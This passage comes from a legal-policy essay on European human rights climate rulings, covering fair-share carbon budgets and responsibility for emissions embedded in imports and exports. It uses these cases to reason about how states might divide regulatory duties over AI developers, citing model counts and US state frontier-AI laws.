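Lawyers disagree about whether a state must calculate a fair share or may quantify its emissions in some other way. In their *Communication in accordance with Rule 9.2* (2025), which 32 other organisations supported, Greenpeace International and Climate Litigation Network argue that states must calculate a fair share. They point out that the Court tied the need for a budget to common but differentiated responsibilities, and said this principle requires states to act on the basis of equity. The Court also rejected Switzerland's claim that it already had something similar to a budget, and noted that Swiss plans exceeded even an equal share per person. According to the groups, the national human rights institutions of Norway, the Netherlands and Switzerland all read the judgment as requiring a fair-share budget. There is also a practical argument, since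 national limits can keep warming to 1.5°C only if they add up to no more than the global budget, and a country that ignores that budget cannot know whether its limit fits.

The looser reading relies on the Court's wording. In a comment on Çalı's article, Pranav Ganesan doubted that a fair-share budget is mandatory, because the judges faulted Switzerland for not even attempting to quantify its remaining emissions budget. The judges also declined to settle the parties' dispute over studies that found Swiss policy inadequate. The passage requiring quantification refers to "national and/or global" commitments, which suggests a state might start from its own goals. The remark about equal shares is also less decisive than the campaign groups suggest, because it comes at the end of a paragraph summarising the applicants' estimate, and it's unclear whether the judges were adopting that estimate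 or only reporting it.

The wording favours the looser reading, since judges who wanted to insist on a fair-share budget had no reason to add "or otherwise". But a state probably cannot use just any number. The Court asked for an equivalent to a carbon budget, which is useful because it can show that a government's targets are too weak. The best interpretation is probably that a state may choose its own formula, but must show how the result relates to the global goal and why its share is equitable.

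### Switzerland adds up its own targets

In October 2024 Switzerland reported to the Committee of Ministers, the body of government representatives that supervises compliance with the Court's judgments. According to EJIL: Talk!, the Swiss government again said that the variety of methods made a national budget difficult to set. It also noted that the Paris Agreement does not require one. During the Paris negotiations Switzerland had favoured agreed reduction targets for each country, but other governments had not accepted them. In March 2025 the Committee asked Switzerland to show that its climate laws relied on quantified national emission limits.

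In its June 2025 reply, the government gave an "implicit carbon budget" of 620 million tonnes for 2021 to 2050. This figure can be reconstructed from Swiss targets, which require emissions to average at least 35 per cent below the 1990 level in the 2020s, 64 per cent below in the 2030s and 89 per cent below in the 2040s. Switzerland emitted roughly 55 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 1990, so the three decades together allow 10 × 55 × (0.65 + 0.36 + 0.11), or 616 million tonnes.

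This calculation does not use the global budget, so if Switzerland weakened its targets, its implicit budget would grow and the targets would still fit within it. KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz's *Fourth communication in accordance with Rule 9* (2026) makes this point by distinguishing how much of the global budget Switzerland intends to claim from how much it is entitled to. A government that had to state its share of the work on AI risk could do the same by adding up what it already spends and calling the total its contribution.

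Including its 2020 emissions, Switzerland plans to emit 0.66 gigatonnes by 2050. The campaign groups Greenpeace International and Climate Litigation Network wrote that, by Switzerland's own calculation, this was 0.33 per cent of what the world could still emit for a 50 per cent chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. As Switzerland has 0.11 per cent of the world's people, they concluded that it intended to use three times an equal per-person share.

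The percentage does not fit the start date. If 0.66 gigatonnes is 0.33 per cent of the total, the total is 200 gigatonnes. But the IPCC's budget from 2020, the year in which the Swiss figure begins, was 500 gigatonnes. Two hundred is what Piers Forster and colleagues estimated in 2024 to be left at the start of that year, after four more years of emissions and some revisions to the method. The comparison therefore sets Swiss emissions from 2020 against a world budget from about 2024. Using the same start date for both gives a different result, assuming that Switzerland emitted about 0.17 gigatonnes from 2020 to 2023:

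| Start of Swiss emissions | Start of world budget | Planned Swiss emissions (Gt) | World budget (Gt) | Swiss share | Multiple of an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2024 | 0.66 | 200 | 0.33% | 3.0 |
| 2020 | 2020 | 0.66 | 500 | 0.13% | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 2024 | 0.49 | 200 | 0.25% | 2.2 |

Switzerland looks much worse when the calculation starts in 2024, because the world budget shrank by more than half in four years while Swiss plans stayed the same. The result also depends on the choice of probability. The applicants calculated an equal share of 0.44 gigatonnes for a 67 per cent chance, and Switzerland's planned 0.66 gigatonnes is one and a half times that amount.

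These multiples are approximate. The Swiss figure includes methane and other greenhouse gases, while the global budget covers only carbon dioxide, so a strict comparison would show a smaller excess, and perhaps none in the second row. But the Swiss targets also count emission cuts that Switzerland pays for abroad. If those cuts do not happen, the country will emit more than 0.66 gigatonnes. The groups' more careful calculation divides the budget equally from 2015, when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. It leaves Switzerland with 0.26 gigatonnes, which its planned emissions would use up before the end of 2032.

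### What the Committee of Ministers accepted

In September 2025 the Committee reviewed Switzerland's compliance with the European Court of Human Rights judgment. It noted that Switzerland had quantified its future emissions "by a method of its choice" and strongly welcomed the new Swiss climate laws. KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz reports that, according to the accompanying notes, the Committee was not in a position to decide how to calculate a national budget. UK Human Rights Blog's *More fallout from the Strasbourg Court’s climate change judgment* (2025) reports that the legal scholars Corina Heri, Charlotte Blattner and Tobias Cadalbert criticised the Committee for concluding that Switzerland had effectively complied.

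The decision is good evidence that the Committee will accept a figure that a state chose itself and did not calculate as a share of a global total. It is weaker evidence of what the Convention means, because every government represented on the Committee would have to meet any standard it set for Switzerland. The Convention allows the Committee, by a two-thirds majority, to ask the Court to interpret a judgment, but the Committee did not do so here.

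The Committee has since focused on whether Switzerland will meet its own targets. It had invited the government to consider an independent body to monitor climate policy, but on 30 September 2026 the government declined to create one (Boillet and Blattner 2026, *Death by a Thousand Cuts*). KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz quotes press reports in which Reto Burkard, the country's top climate official, said in October 2025 that Switzerland would miss its 2030 target by a wide margin. The country planned to obtain 34 million tonnes of reductions abroad, about a third of the total, but had certificates for only 13,649 tonnes.

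In its latest decision, published on 4 December 2026, the Committee asked Switzerland to explain how it would meet the 2030 target, which current plans might miss, and how it would monitor its policy effectively, according to Südostschweiz's *Europarat verlangt von der Schweiz mehr Einsatz beim Klimaschutz*. The Committee welcomed an outside expert review that Switzerland had commissioned. But it kept the case open and will return to it by December 2027, as Ziegler (2026) notes in *Council of Europe wants Switzerland to act on ECHR climate ruling*. The applicants still want a fair budget, and Anliker (2026) says in a Greenpeace press release, *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil*, that they have shown the authorities how to calculate one.

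### Judging a target without setting one

The International Court of Justice gave some support to the idea of fair shares in its advisory opinion of July 2025. Under the Paris Agreement each country chooses its own climate pledge, but the judges held that the pledge must reflect the country's highest possible ambition and be capable of contributing adequately to the 1.5°C goal. The standard varies between countries according to their historical emissions, level of development and national circumstances, among other things. These factors closely resemble historical responsibility and capability. The opinion makes it harder for a government to argue that its past emissions are irrelevant to its pledge, but a government cannot use it to calculate an emissions budget because the judges did not say how much weight each factor should carry.

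On 28 January 2026 the District Court of The Hague applied these ideas to actual targets, in a case Greenpeace had brought against the Netherlands over its treatment of Bonaire, a Caribbean island that belongs to the country. Greenpeace asked the court to order the state to bring its territorial emissions to net zero by 2040, or by 2030 if the state could count reductions it financed abroad. It also wanted a national carbon budget consistent with the country's fair share. The court found the existing targets insufficient but did not replace them with figures of its own.

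In *The Bonaire Climate Case* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Elbert de Jong and Harro van Asselt explain that the judges mainly examined the state's reasons. Dutch emissions per person were well above the world's average budget per person, and the government had not explained why that was equitable. The judges also faulted the state for grandfathering, which means using past emissions as the baseline for its targets. They found no clear figure for the remaining national budget and no intermediate targets between 2030 and 2050, and they thought the state would probably miss its goals.

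The judges did use one outside number, a 43 per cent cut in global emissions between 2019 and 2030. Governments at a UN climate conference in Sharm el-Sheikh had recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C required this cut. The court treated it as a minimum for developed countries and saw strong indications that the Dutch and EU targets fell below it. De Jong and van Asselt think the court went too far here, because it gave a conference decision much the same force as a treaty without explaining why.

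The Netherlands has 18 months to change its rules. Greenpeace can go back to court if it thinks the new targets are still too weak, but the judges could not then impose a specific reduction because they have already dismissed that claim. De Jong and van Asselt see this as a way to protect people's rights while leaving the political choice to government, at a time when Dutch politicians accuse the courts of overreach. They also doubt that the ruling is clear enough about which methods of calculating a fair share would be acceptable. If the state chose equal shares from 2026, for example, and Greenpeace insisted on counting from 1990, the court would have to decide which methods are acceptable, a question it avoided in this ruling.

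French courts have avoided deciding what a country's fair share is by holding the state to figures it had already adopted. French carbon budgets cover periods of several years and are based on the country's own targets, not on a division of what the world can still emit. The state exceeded its first budget, for 2015 to 2018, by about 62 million tonnes. In a case that campaigners called the *Affaire du siècle*, the Paris Administrative Court held the state responsible for the resulting ecological damage. In October 2021 it ordered the government to make up the 15 million tonnes that later reductions had not already offset. A few months earlier, in *Grande-Synthe*, France's highest administrative court had ordered further measures to bring emissions 40 per cent below the 1990 level by 2030. Neither court needed to decide whether France's targets amounted to a fair share, so under this approach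 a country that set a weaker target would find it easier to defend itself in court.

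## How the Court treated emissions embedded in Switzerland's imports

The national targets in these cases all start from what a country emits inside its own borders. This suits Switzerland, which has almost no heavy industry and imports many of its goods from countries that have more. The women who sued Switzerland argued that the emissions from making those goods should count too. The European Court of Human Rights agreed to consider the argument but decided the case without saying whether it was right.

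Lawyers now disagree about whether Switzerland has a duty to deal with these emissions. Their disagreement matters for AI because many countries will mostly use systems that other countries build and run, and those systems may harm people in the countries that use them.

### Two ways to count a country's emissions

Territorial accounting counts what is released inside a state's borders, and governments use it when they report their emissions under the UN climate treaties. Consumption accounting counts what a country's demand causes, wherever the emissions occur. It therefore includes embedded emissions, which are released abroad in making goods that the country imports and consumes. A simple identity connects the two methods:

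consumption emissions = territorial emissions − emissions embedded in exports + emissions embedded in imports

If a Swiss factory makes a machine for a Brazilian customer, the emissions from making it count toward Brazil's total instead of Switzerland's. If someone in Zurich buys a laptop made in China, the emissions from making it count toward Switzerland's total.

The choice of method makes a large difference to Switzerland. According to Reich, it emitted 4.6 tonnes of greenhouse gases per inhabitant at home in 2023, but 11.3 tonnes if imports and international flights are included. The second figure is slightly higher than Germany's or Japan's and well above the world average of about 6, but much lower than the United States' 18.1. Reich says the domestic figure is so much lower because Swiss electricity production is largely free of carbon dioxide, the country has hardly any heavy industry,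 and the figure leaves out international flights, which would add about 13 per cent.

The European Court of Human Rights cited an official estimate that imports made up 70 per cent of Switzerland's footprint in 2015. Swiss consumers therefore caused about 2.3 tonnes of emissions abroad for every tonne at home. Applied to a footprint of 11.3 tonnes per person, the estimate gives 7.9 tonnes abroad and 3.4 at home. Switzerland emits 4.6 tonnes per person on its own territory, so the remaining 1.2 must come from making exports (4.6 − 1.2 + 7.9 = 11.3). These numbers are rough because they come from different years and treat flights differently.

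The method also affects how quickly Switzerland uses up a carbon budget. The equal share of about 51 tonnes per person from 2020 would last 11 years at 4.6 tonnes a year, but only four and a half years at 11.3. Both periods are somewhat too short because the annual figures include methane and other gases that the budget leaves out, but the difference between the two periods is large enough to change what a fair Swiss target would be.

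### Whether imports were part of the case

The applicants first developed their argument about imports in October 2021, almost eleven months after they applied to the Court. The Swiss government objected that this was a new complaint and came too late. It also said that the applicants had never raised the point in the Swiss courts, where they had asked only for cuts on Swiss territory. Both objections rely on established rules. The Court may choose the legal grounds for its decision, but it cannot decide a case on facts that the complaint does not cover, and applicants must normally give their national courts the first chance to put things right.

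The judges rejected the objections unanimously. They thought the original complaint, that Switzerland was not cutting emissions in line with the 1.5°C limit, was general enough to include imports. In an annex to their application, the women had asked Switzerland to do everything in its power "to do its share", which suggested that they meant the country's whole contribution to warming. The Swiss courts had never examined the substance of the case, so they had taken no position on imports. The Swiss environment ministry had turned the women away because they wanted to reduce emissions worldwide and not only in their immediate surroundings. That made it harder for the government to argue later that the women had complained only about emissions at home.

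The judges also relied on Switzerland's own environment office, which had written that the country must record the emissions its demand causes abroad as well as those at home. Because imports made up so much of the footprint, the judges found it "difficult, if not impossible" to discuss Switzerland's responsibility without considering them. This passage is the judgment's strongest support for holding states responsible for the emissions embedded in their imports.

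But three paragraphs later the judges qualified this, accepting the complaint about imports "without prejudice to the examination of the actual effects" of embedded emissions on Switzerland's responsibility under the Convention. This meant that the applicants could argue about imports, but the judges had not yet decided whether the argument was correct.

### Why the Court had jurisdiction

Under Article 1 of the Convention, states must secure rights to everyone within their jurisdiction. The Swiss government accepted that this covered the applicants' complaint about emissions in Switzerland, but denied that it covered their complaint about emissions abroad. It argued that a state does not gain jurisdiction over events in another country merely because its conduct contributes to them or because it could do something about them. It added that Swiss authorities had no direct control over foreign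 factories, and that the system of climate treaties makes each state responsible for emissions on its own territory.

The applicants replied that this misunderstood their complaint, since they were not asking Switzerland to act outside its territory or claiming that it had violated the rights of anyone living abroad. The judges agreed that there was no real issue of jurisdiction. All the applicants lived in Switzerland, so Switzerland had to answer for any violation of their rights attributable to it. The foreign origin of the emissions instead affected whether Switzerland was responsible for the harm they did, which the judges said they would examine with the merits of the case, "if necessary".

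The Court's refusal to let young people in Portugal sue other countries is consistent with this, because jurisdiction depends on where the person lives and not on where the emissions come from. Gerd Winter, who was counsel for outside parties that intervened in both cases, draws out the consequences in *Climate Protection before the European Court of Human Rights* (2024). The Portuguese applicants had also complained about other countries' imports and exports. The Court did not discuss this specifically, but Winter thinks the refusal must extend to it. If a state has no jurisdiction over people abroad who are harmed by its domestic emissions, it has none over people abroad who are harmed by its trade. For Switzerland, the position is as follows:

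| Where the emissions occur | Where the person harmed lives | Does Switzerland have jurisdiction? | Is Switzerland responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Switzerland | Yes | Yes, the Court found a violation |
| Abroad, in making Swiss imports | Switzerland | Yes | Not decided |
| Switzerland | Abroad | No | Does not arise |
| Abroad, in making Swiss imports | Abroad | No, if Winter is right | Does not arise |

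Winter criticizes the third row. He would prefer a state's legal duties to extend as far as its power to intervene. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights takes this approach, looking at whether a state controls the activity that causes harm abroad. The European Court feared that almost anyone in the world affected by climate change could then bring a case against a European state. Winter would add limits to prevent this, such as requiring that the harm be catastrophic and inescapable.

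### What the judges left undecided

The Court did not mention imports in the 20 paragraphs where it applied the law to Switzerland's climate policy. It criticised Switzerland for setting too weak a target for 2020 and then missing it. Emissions between 2013 and 2020 averaged only about 11 per cent below the 1990 level, against a target of 20 per cent. The Court also found that Swiss law had no targets for 2025 to 2030 and no carbon budget or similar limit. All of these failings concerned Switzerland's own emissions and its plans for cutting them.

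The applicants used the phrase "external emissions" for the emissions from imports. When the judges later use it in these paragraphs to describe a bill from 2017, they mean emission cuts that Switzerland planned to pay for in other countries.

Even the applicants' budget calculation left out emissions embedded in imports, because it used the national greenhouse gas inventory, which counts only emissions released within Switzerland. The conclusion that Switzerland planned to emit more than an equal share is therefore based on a lower emissions figure than one that included imports.

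The judges concluded that the failings they had found were enough for a violation of Article 8. They had said they would consider responsibility for imports only if necessary, and they evidently decided it was not. Courts often avoid a difficult question when an easier one settles the case, so the judges' silence on imports is weak evidence of how they would have ruled.

### Does Switzerland need a climate-friendly trade policy?

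Some lawyers nevertheless think the judgment creates a duty to deal with imports. In Columbia Law School's *International Trade and “Embedded Emissions” after KlimaSeniorinnen*, Geraldo Vidigal of the University of Amsterdam argues that it very nearly obliges Switzerland to direct its trade policy towards cutting emissions. He relies on the judges' statement that they could hardly discuss Swiss responsibility without considering imports, their rejection of the government's objection about jurisdiction, and each state's duty to set a pathway to net zero that reflects its own sources of emissions. If most of Switzerland's contribution to warming comes from its imports, a pathway that ignores them would leave most of it unaddressed.

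This is a reasonable argument about what Switzerland ought to do, but Vidigal reads too much into the judgment. Vidigal says the Court found the emissions from imports "attributable" to Switzerland. The judges used that word when reporting what Swiss authorities had accepted in their environmental statistics. A statistician can attribute emissions to a country's consumers without implying that its government has broken the law. In ruling on jurisdiction, the judges also decided less than Vidigal suggests. They treated the government's point that it had no control over foreign factories as irrelevant to jurisdiction but did not reject it, so the government could raise it again in a dispute about responsibility.

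Other passages count against Vidigal's reading. The most important is the reservation about responsibility, which he does not discuss. The judges also said that a state's climate responsibilities lie "within its own territorial jurisdiction". When they said that a state must define its own pathway, they referred to the sources and levels of emissions and other relevant factors "within its jurisdiction". Their list of what a national climate policy must contain includes no trade measures.

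The territorial wording is not decisive, though, because it is clearer about where Switzerland has to act than about which emissions it has to act on. A rule about which steel a builder in Zurich may buy is a measure within Swiss territory, even if its purpose is to cut emissions from a steelworks in India.

Several other readers agree with Vidigal, at least in part. Winter writes that the Court treats a state as answerable for embedded emissions, but only towards people who live there. The paragraph he cites, on jurisdiction, supports the limit to residents better than it supports the claim that the state is answerable. Germanwatch likewise says in *European Human Rights Grow Teeth* (2024) that the Court acknowledged a country's responsibility for emissions caused abroad. In *KlimaSeniorinnen Judgment* (2025), Cordelia Bähr says that states must take the emissions from imports into account.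 Neither is a neutral reader, since Bähr was the applicants' lead counsel and Germanwatch, an environmental organisation, intervened in the case.

Bähr can also cite Judge Eicke, who dissented on the main issue and complained that the majority had imposed a new duty on states covering both embedded emissions and those from their own territory. His view deserves some weight because he took part in the deliberations, but a dissenting judge who thinks the majority went too far has a reason to describe its ruling broadly. Eicke had voted to let the complaint about imports proceed.

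Events since the judgment give the broad reading little support. The Committee of Ministers accepted the "implicit carbon budget" that Switzerland later reported to it, although that budget starts from Switzerland's territorial emissions in 1990 and includes nothing for imports. The question still seems open, since a future applicant could quote the judges' remark about the difficulty of ignoring imports and the government could quote their reservation.

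### What an importing state can control

If the Court returns to the question, much will depend on how it answers the objection that Switzerland does not control foreign factories. That lack of control is real, but it may not relieve Switzerland of responsibility, because under the Court's causation test a state can be responsible for neglecting a reasonable measure that had a real prospect of reducing the harm. Switzerland cannot order an Indian steelworks to change its furnaces, but it can decide what enters the country and on what terms.

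The European Union already plans to do this through its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which will charge importers from 2027 for the emissions embedded in six categories of products. The charge is meant to prevent carbon leakage, in which emissions rise abroad as they fall at home because producers move to countries with laxer climate rules or lose customers to competitors there. Vidigal thinks Switzerland could copy the charge, require proof that goods were made with low emissions, or in extreme cases ban some imports. He notes that the EU's aim is narrower than the duty he finds in the judgment. The EU wants foreign producers to face the same carbon price as EU producers, while Switzerland would have to reduce the emissions that its consumption causes.

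Trade law would probably allow such measures. According to Vidigal, a state may restrict trade for environmental reasons if the restriction actually contributes to its aim and does not discriminate between countries. In a dispute over palm oil, a World Trade Organization panel accepted that climate change affects every member's territory, so any member may take genuine and even-handed measures against it. A Swiss charge might discriminate, however, if it covered mostly imports and spared equally polluting Swiss products. It is also unclear whether countries with similar carbon prices could exempt one another, or whether Switzerland should go easier on poorer exporters under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. Vidigal expects resistance from developing countries, which may see the charge as an attempt to deny them the path by which Europe became rich.

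A small importer's measures might also do little to reduce emissions. A steel company could send its cleanest steel to Switzerland and sell the rest elsewhere without changing its total emissions. An applicant would therefore need evidence that a particular Swiss measure would work, and could not rely on the size of the footprint alone.

### Counting the same tonne twice

The government's remaining objection, that the climate treaties assign emissions by territory, raises an arithmetic problem. Suppose an Indian steelworks emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide in making steel for Swiss builders. Territorial accounting assigns all 100 tonnes to India, while consumption accounting assigns them all to Switzerland. Either method works if every country uses it, because one country's embedded imports are another's embedded exports and the global total is the same.

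Mixing the methods counts the same emissions twice. If India has to count the steelworks' emissions because the plant is in India, and Switzerland has to count them because Swiss builders bought the steel, the two countries together account for 200 tonnes when only 100 were emitted. Switzerland's accounting identity subtracts exports for this reason. A court that added imported emissions to the territorial total without subtracting exported ones or adjusting India's figure would no longer be dividing a global budget.

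Counting emissions twice in this way is unfair to the countries, but it does not endanger the climate, because it leaves them less room to emit. Two other mistakes are more dangerous. If Switzerland pays to clean up the steelworks and both countries claim the cut, they will report twice the reduction that took place. And if each country chooses the method that suits it, India could say the steel was made for Switzerland while Switzerland said it was made in India, and neither would count the 100 tonnes.

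Double counting matters much less for a duty to take care than for a budget. India can regulate the steelworks while Switzerland regulates what its builders buy, and neither measure replaces the other. Under the Court's rule, each state answers separately for its own conduct, so their responsibilities need not add up to 100 per cent. The steelmaker might pay twice for the same emissions, but Switzerland could avoid this by crediting any carbon price already paid in India. The same distinction would apply to AI. If states agreed on a worldwide ceiling for computing power, they would have to decide whether a training run counted towards the total of the country that hosted it or the country that ordered it. With safety checks, the developer's government and the government of a country where hospitals use the model could each carry out its own.

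### Norway's exported oil and gas

The Court has since considered the opposite case, emissions from fuel that a country exports and others burn abroad. In *Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway*, decided on 28 October 2025, two environmental organisations and six young people challenged ten licences to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Norway had granted the licences in 2016 without fully assessing their effects on the climate. According to the applicants, about 95 per cent of the emissions from Norwegian oil and gas occur after export, so an assessment limited to emissions within Norway would have left out nearly all of them.

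The applicants argued that a state is more responsible for the fuel it exports than for the goods it imports. They said an importing state has limited control over the many sources of its imported emissions, whereas Norway alone decides whether to extract its oil. Norway replied that the climate treaties do not make one state responsible for emissions from another's territory. It accepted that it should assess the emissions from burning exported fuel, but only at the final stage of approval, when a company submits its plan for developing a field.

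The European Court of Human Rights found a close enough link between the licences and the harm from climate change for Article 8 to apply. Exploration does not always lead to production, but in Norway there can be no production without it. The companies had since given up all ten licences, but this did not change the Court's conclusion, partly because the authorities had later licensed one of the areas again.

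The judges then set out what Article 8 requires before a state authorises a petroleum project:

- The environmental assessment must be timely and comprehensive, made in good faith and based on the best available science. It must at least quantify the expected greenhouse gas emissions, including those from burning the fuel at home and abroad.
- The authorities must assess whether the project is compatible with their duties under national and international law to act against climate change.
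- The public must have an informed say while all options are still open.

The judges agreed that Norway's process in 2016 had been incomplete, because the authorities had put off assessing exported emissions. But the judges found no violation, since the authorities could still assess these emissions before approving production. They relied on the government's assurance that it would do so in future and on two rulings. Norway's Supreme Court had held that the state must refuse a plan if climate considerations require it, and the EFTA Court, which interprets European economic law for Norway, had recently ruled on environmental assessments. The judges were less comfortable with Norway's past approval of several projects, apparently without any such assessment, and warned that widespread exemptions could defeat the purpose of the rule.

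*Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg* (Heri and Jamali, 2025) reports that the Court was unanimous in finding no violation, and that it also rejected claims about discrimination, climate anxiety and Indigenous rights. The judgment became final on 28 January 2026.

Norway now has to find out how much its exported fuel will emit, but the Court did not order it to sell less or to count those emissions in its own carbon budget. The applicants wanted Norway to stop opening new fields, but the judges held that this general complaint about petroleum policy was outside the case, which concerned only how Norway had decided on one set of licences. The second requirement could still affect exports, but if Norway's international duties cover only emissions on its own territory, as its government maintains, a project could meet that requirement however much its customers would emit.

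The judgment does not settle Switzerland's responsibility for imports. But if a state must estimate the foreign emissions from the fuel it sells, an applicant could argue that, as a modest first step, the state should also estimate those from the goods it buys before deciding on its climate or trade policy. The analogy is imperfect because Norway was approving a specific project, while Swiss imports result from millions of separate purchases. Still, Switzerland would have little trouble meeting such a duty because its environment office already publishes the figures.

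### From imported goods to imported dangers

The Court's reasoning on jurisdiction is not specific to carbon dioxide. Suppose a Californian company trains an AI model carelessly, and the model later helps criminals shut down a hospital in Zurich. No court has decided such a case, but by analogy with the Swiss judgment, Switzerland could not have the patients' complaint dismissed merely because the company and its computers were in the United States. The patients live in Switzerland and were harmed there, which is enough for jurisdiction.

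They would still have to show that Switzerland was responsible, and might succeed if the government had neglected a reasonable precaution of its own, such as making hospitals keep backup systems. It would be harder to hold Switzerland responsible for the careless training in California on the ground that Swiss customers had helped pay for it by buying the company's services. That claim would resemble the one about imported goods, and the Court has not yet decided whether a state is responsible for how its imports are made.

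## Sharing duties by where AI developers are based

American authorities can stop a Californian company from training a model carelessly, while Swiss authorities can only prepare for the consequences. One way to divide AI duties therefore makes each state responsible for the developers based on its territory. Each state's share then depends on how many frontier developers it has, or how many models they build there. This argument still relies on analogy, though factories and waste tips are a closer analogy than the climate.

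The European Court of Human Rights already requires states to regulate the licensing, setting-up, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, and to make everyone involved take practical precautions. For AI, this could mean requiring a licence for a large training run, checking that a model under test cannot reach the internet, protecting the finished model from theft and sending in inspectors. All of these measures require legal power over the developer's premises, computers or staff, which normally only its host state has.

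If each state controls the AI developers based in its territory, the duty doesn't have to be divided into percentages. States need to calculate their shares of developers only if they want to use those shares to divide something else, such as the cost of an international inspectorate.

### What it means to be based somewhere

OpenAI is a Delaware company with its principal place of business in San Francisco, according to a complaint by the Florida Attorney General's Office. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) described its rival xAI as formed in Nevada, with its principal place of business also in San Francisco. For Switzerland, the United States is the host of both companies, whether the host is determined by place of incorporation or by headquarters.

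The answer is less clear for a company that works in several countries. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per inhabitant, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field by a Stanford University institute. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all opened research offices in Zurich. Suppose a Californian company, incorporated in Delaware, employs 100 researchers in Zurich who devise a new training method. The company uses the method to train a model in Texas and keeps a second copy of the model in Abu Dhabi. Five plausible tests of where it is based give three different countries:

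| Test | Host state | What the host could do | How quickly the company could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | United States | Change the company's legal duties or dissolve it | Weeks |
| Headquarters | United States | Question the directors and order them to stop | Months |
| Research staff | Switzerland, for the Zurich team | Inspect the office and forbid the work there | Months or years |
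| Place of training | United States | Inspect the data centre and halt the training run | By the next training run |
| Place of storage | United States and United Arab Emirates | Require security and seize the copy | Hours or days |

The times are rough guesses, but the order matters, because a test that depends on something easy to move is easy to evade.

Switzerland would be a host under the research-staff test. Swiss inspectors could ask the Zurich team what it was building, but they could not switch off the computers in Texas. Since a state's duty depends partly on how far it can reduce the risk, the states could divide the work according to what each can do. Switzerland would supervise the office and warn the American authorities if it found something alarming. The United Arab Emirates would guard the copy in Abu Dhabi against theft, and the United States would do the rest.

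If states need to count each developer in only one place, its headquarters seems the best test, since the directors can order the company to stop work everywhere. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, instead applies based on what a company does. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law covers whoever "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. A company that paid a contractor to train its model abroad would probably still count as the developer.

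### How many models each country produces

Stanford HAI takes its country counts from a database kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch selects "notable" models by hand, for reasons such as advancing the state of the art, historical significance or frequent citation. It listed 95 for 2025:

| Country | Notable models, 2025 | Share of the 95 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 53% |
| China | 30 | 32% |
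| United Kingdom | 1 | 1% |
| Netherlands | 0 (inferred) | 0% |
| Switzerland | 0 (inferred) | 0% |
| United Arab Emirates | Not shown | Unknown |

South Korea had five, and France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. The zeros for the Netherlands and Switzerland are inferred from Europe's total of two, which Britain and France account for if the total includes Britain. The published counts add to 89, so at least six models came from places that the chart leaves out or have no country assigned. Some of these may be from the United Arab Emirates.

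These numbers depend heavily on how "based in" is defined. A model counts for a country if at least one author of the paper introducing it belongs to an institution based there, so one model can count for several countries. Read literally, this rule would put Switzerland on the list if a single Google researcher in Zurich co-wrote such a paper. Switzerland's count of zero suggests that Epoch treats that researcher as working for an American institution. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019*, which uses a related Epoch dataset, refers to the location of the authors' "primary organization", which would count the Zurich researcher under the United States.

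The United Kingdom's single model probably results from the same choice. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, has its headquarters in London. Google released 12 notable models in 2025, and Stanford HAI's ranking of organisations includes DeepMind's work under Google. If all 12 counted as British, the United Kingdom's total could rise from one to as many as 13. The country now has almost no duty as a host, but that total would make it the third largest host in the world.

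The result also depends on which models are counted. A notable model is not necessarily dangerous, and OpenAI's 19 models in 2025 differed greatly in what they could do. Epoch AI also has a narrower category of frontier models, which were among the top five by training compute when they were released, and a broader category of large-scale models, which were trained with more than 10²³ calculations. Counting large-scale models would give Switzerland at least one, Apertus, which a group of Swiss public institutions released in 2025.

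Even last year's figures can change because, as Stanford HAI explained, Epoch keeps adding older models to its database. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's model count had doubled from 15 in a year, but Stanford HAI found that releases fell in every major region in 2025. The apparent doubling probably came from comparing the new figure with an outdated one. Governments that paid into a common fund based on such a count would need rules for correcting it.

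### What American states require of developers

Individual US states do much of the regulating of American developers. In 2025 federal policy moved towards deregulation while state legislatures passed a record number of AI bills, according to Stanford HAI. California has the most at stake because it attracted $218 billion of the country's $285.9 billion in private AI investment that year, as The Next Web reported.

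California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties for developers, some of which apply only to the largest:

- publishing a framework that explains how the company manages catastrophic risk
- publishing a report before making a new frontier model available to others
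- sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services
- reporting critical safety incidents to the same office

The risk assessments in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) are the most relevant to a host's duty because they concern a developer's internal use of its own models. Only a host is well placed to demand information about a model that nobody outside the company can use.

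New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White. Like California's law, the Act requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but they have 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

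New York's law covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, while California's has no specific wording about activity in California, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). New York therefore acts partly as a host and partly as a place of use, and can regulate a model developed in California once New Yorkers have access to it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* suggests that this location requirement could help the law survive a challenge under the Dormant Commerce Clause, a doctrine that limits how far a US state may interfere with interstate trade.

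Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Of the measures on the European Court's list, the three laws are strongest on information and weakest on licensing. A developer in California writes its own safety framework and does not need the state's permission to start training. The Court might accept this from a state within its jurisdiction, since it gives governments a wide choice of means. But a complainant could argue that disclosure alone doesn't oblige a company to take the practical precautions the Court requires, especially if the company's framework is weak.

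### A danger that arose before release

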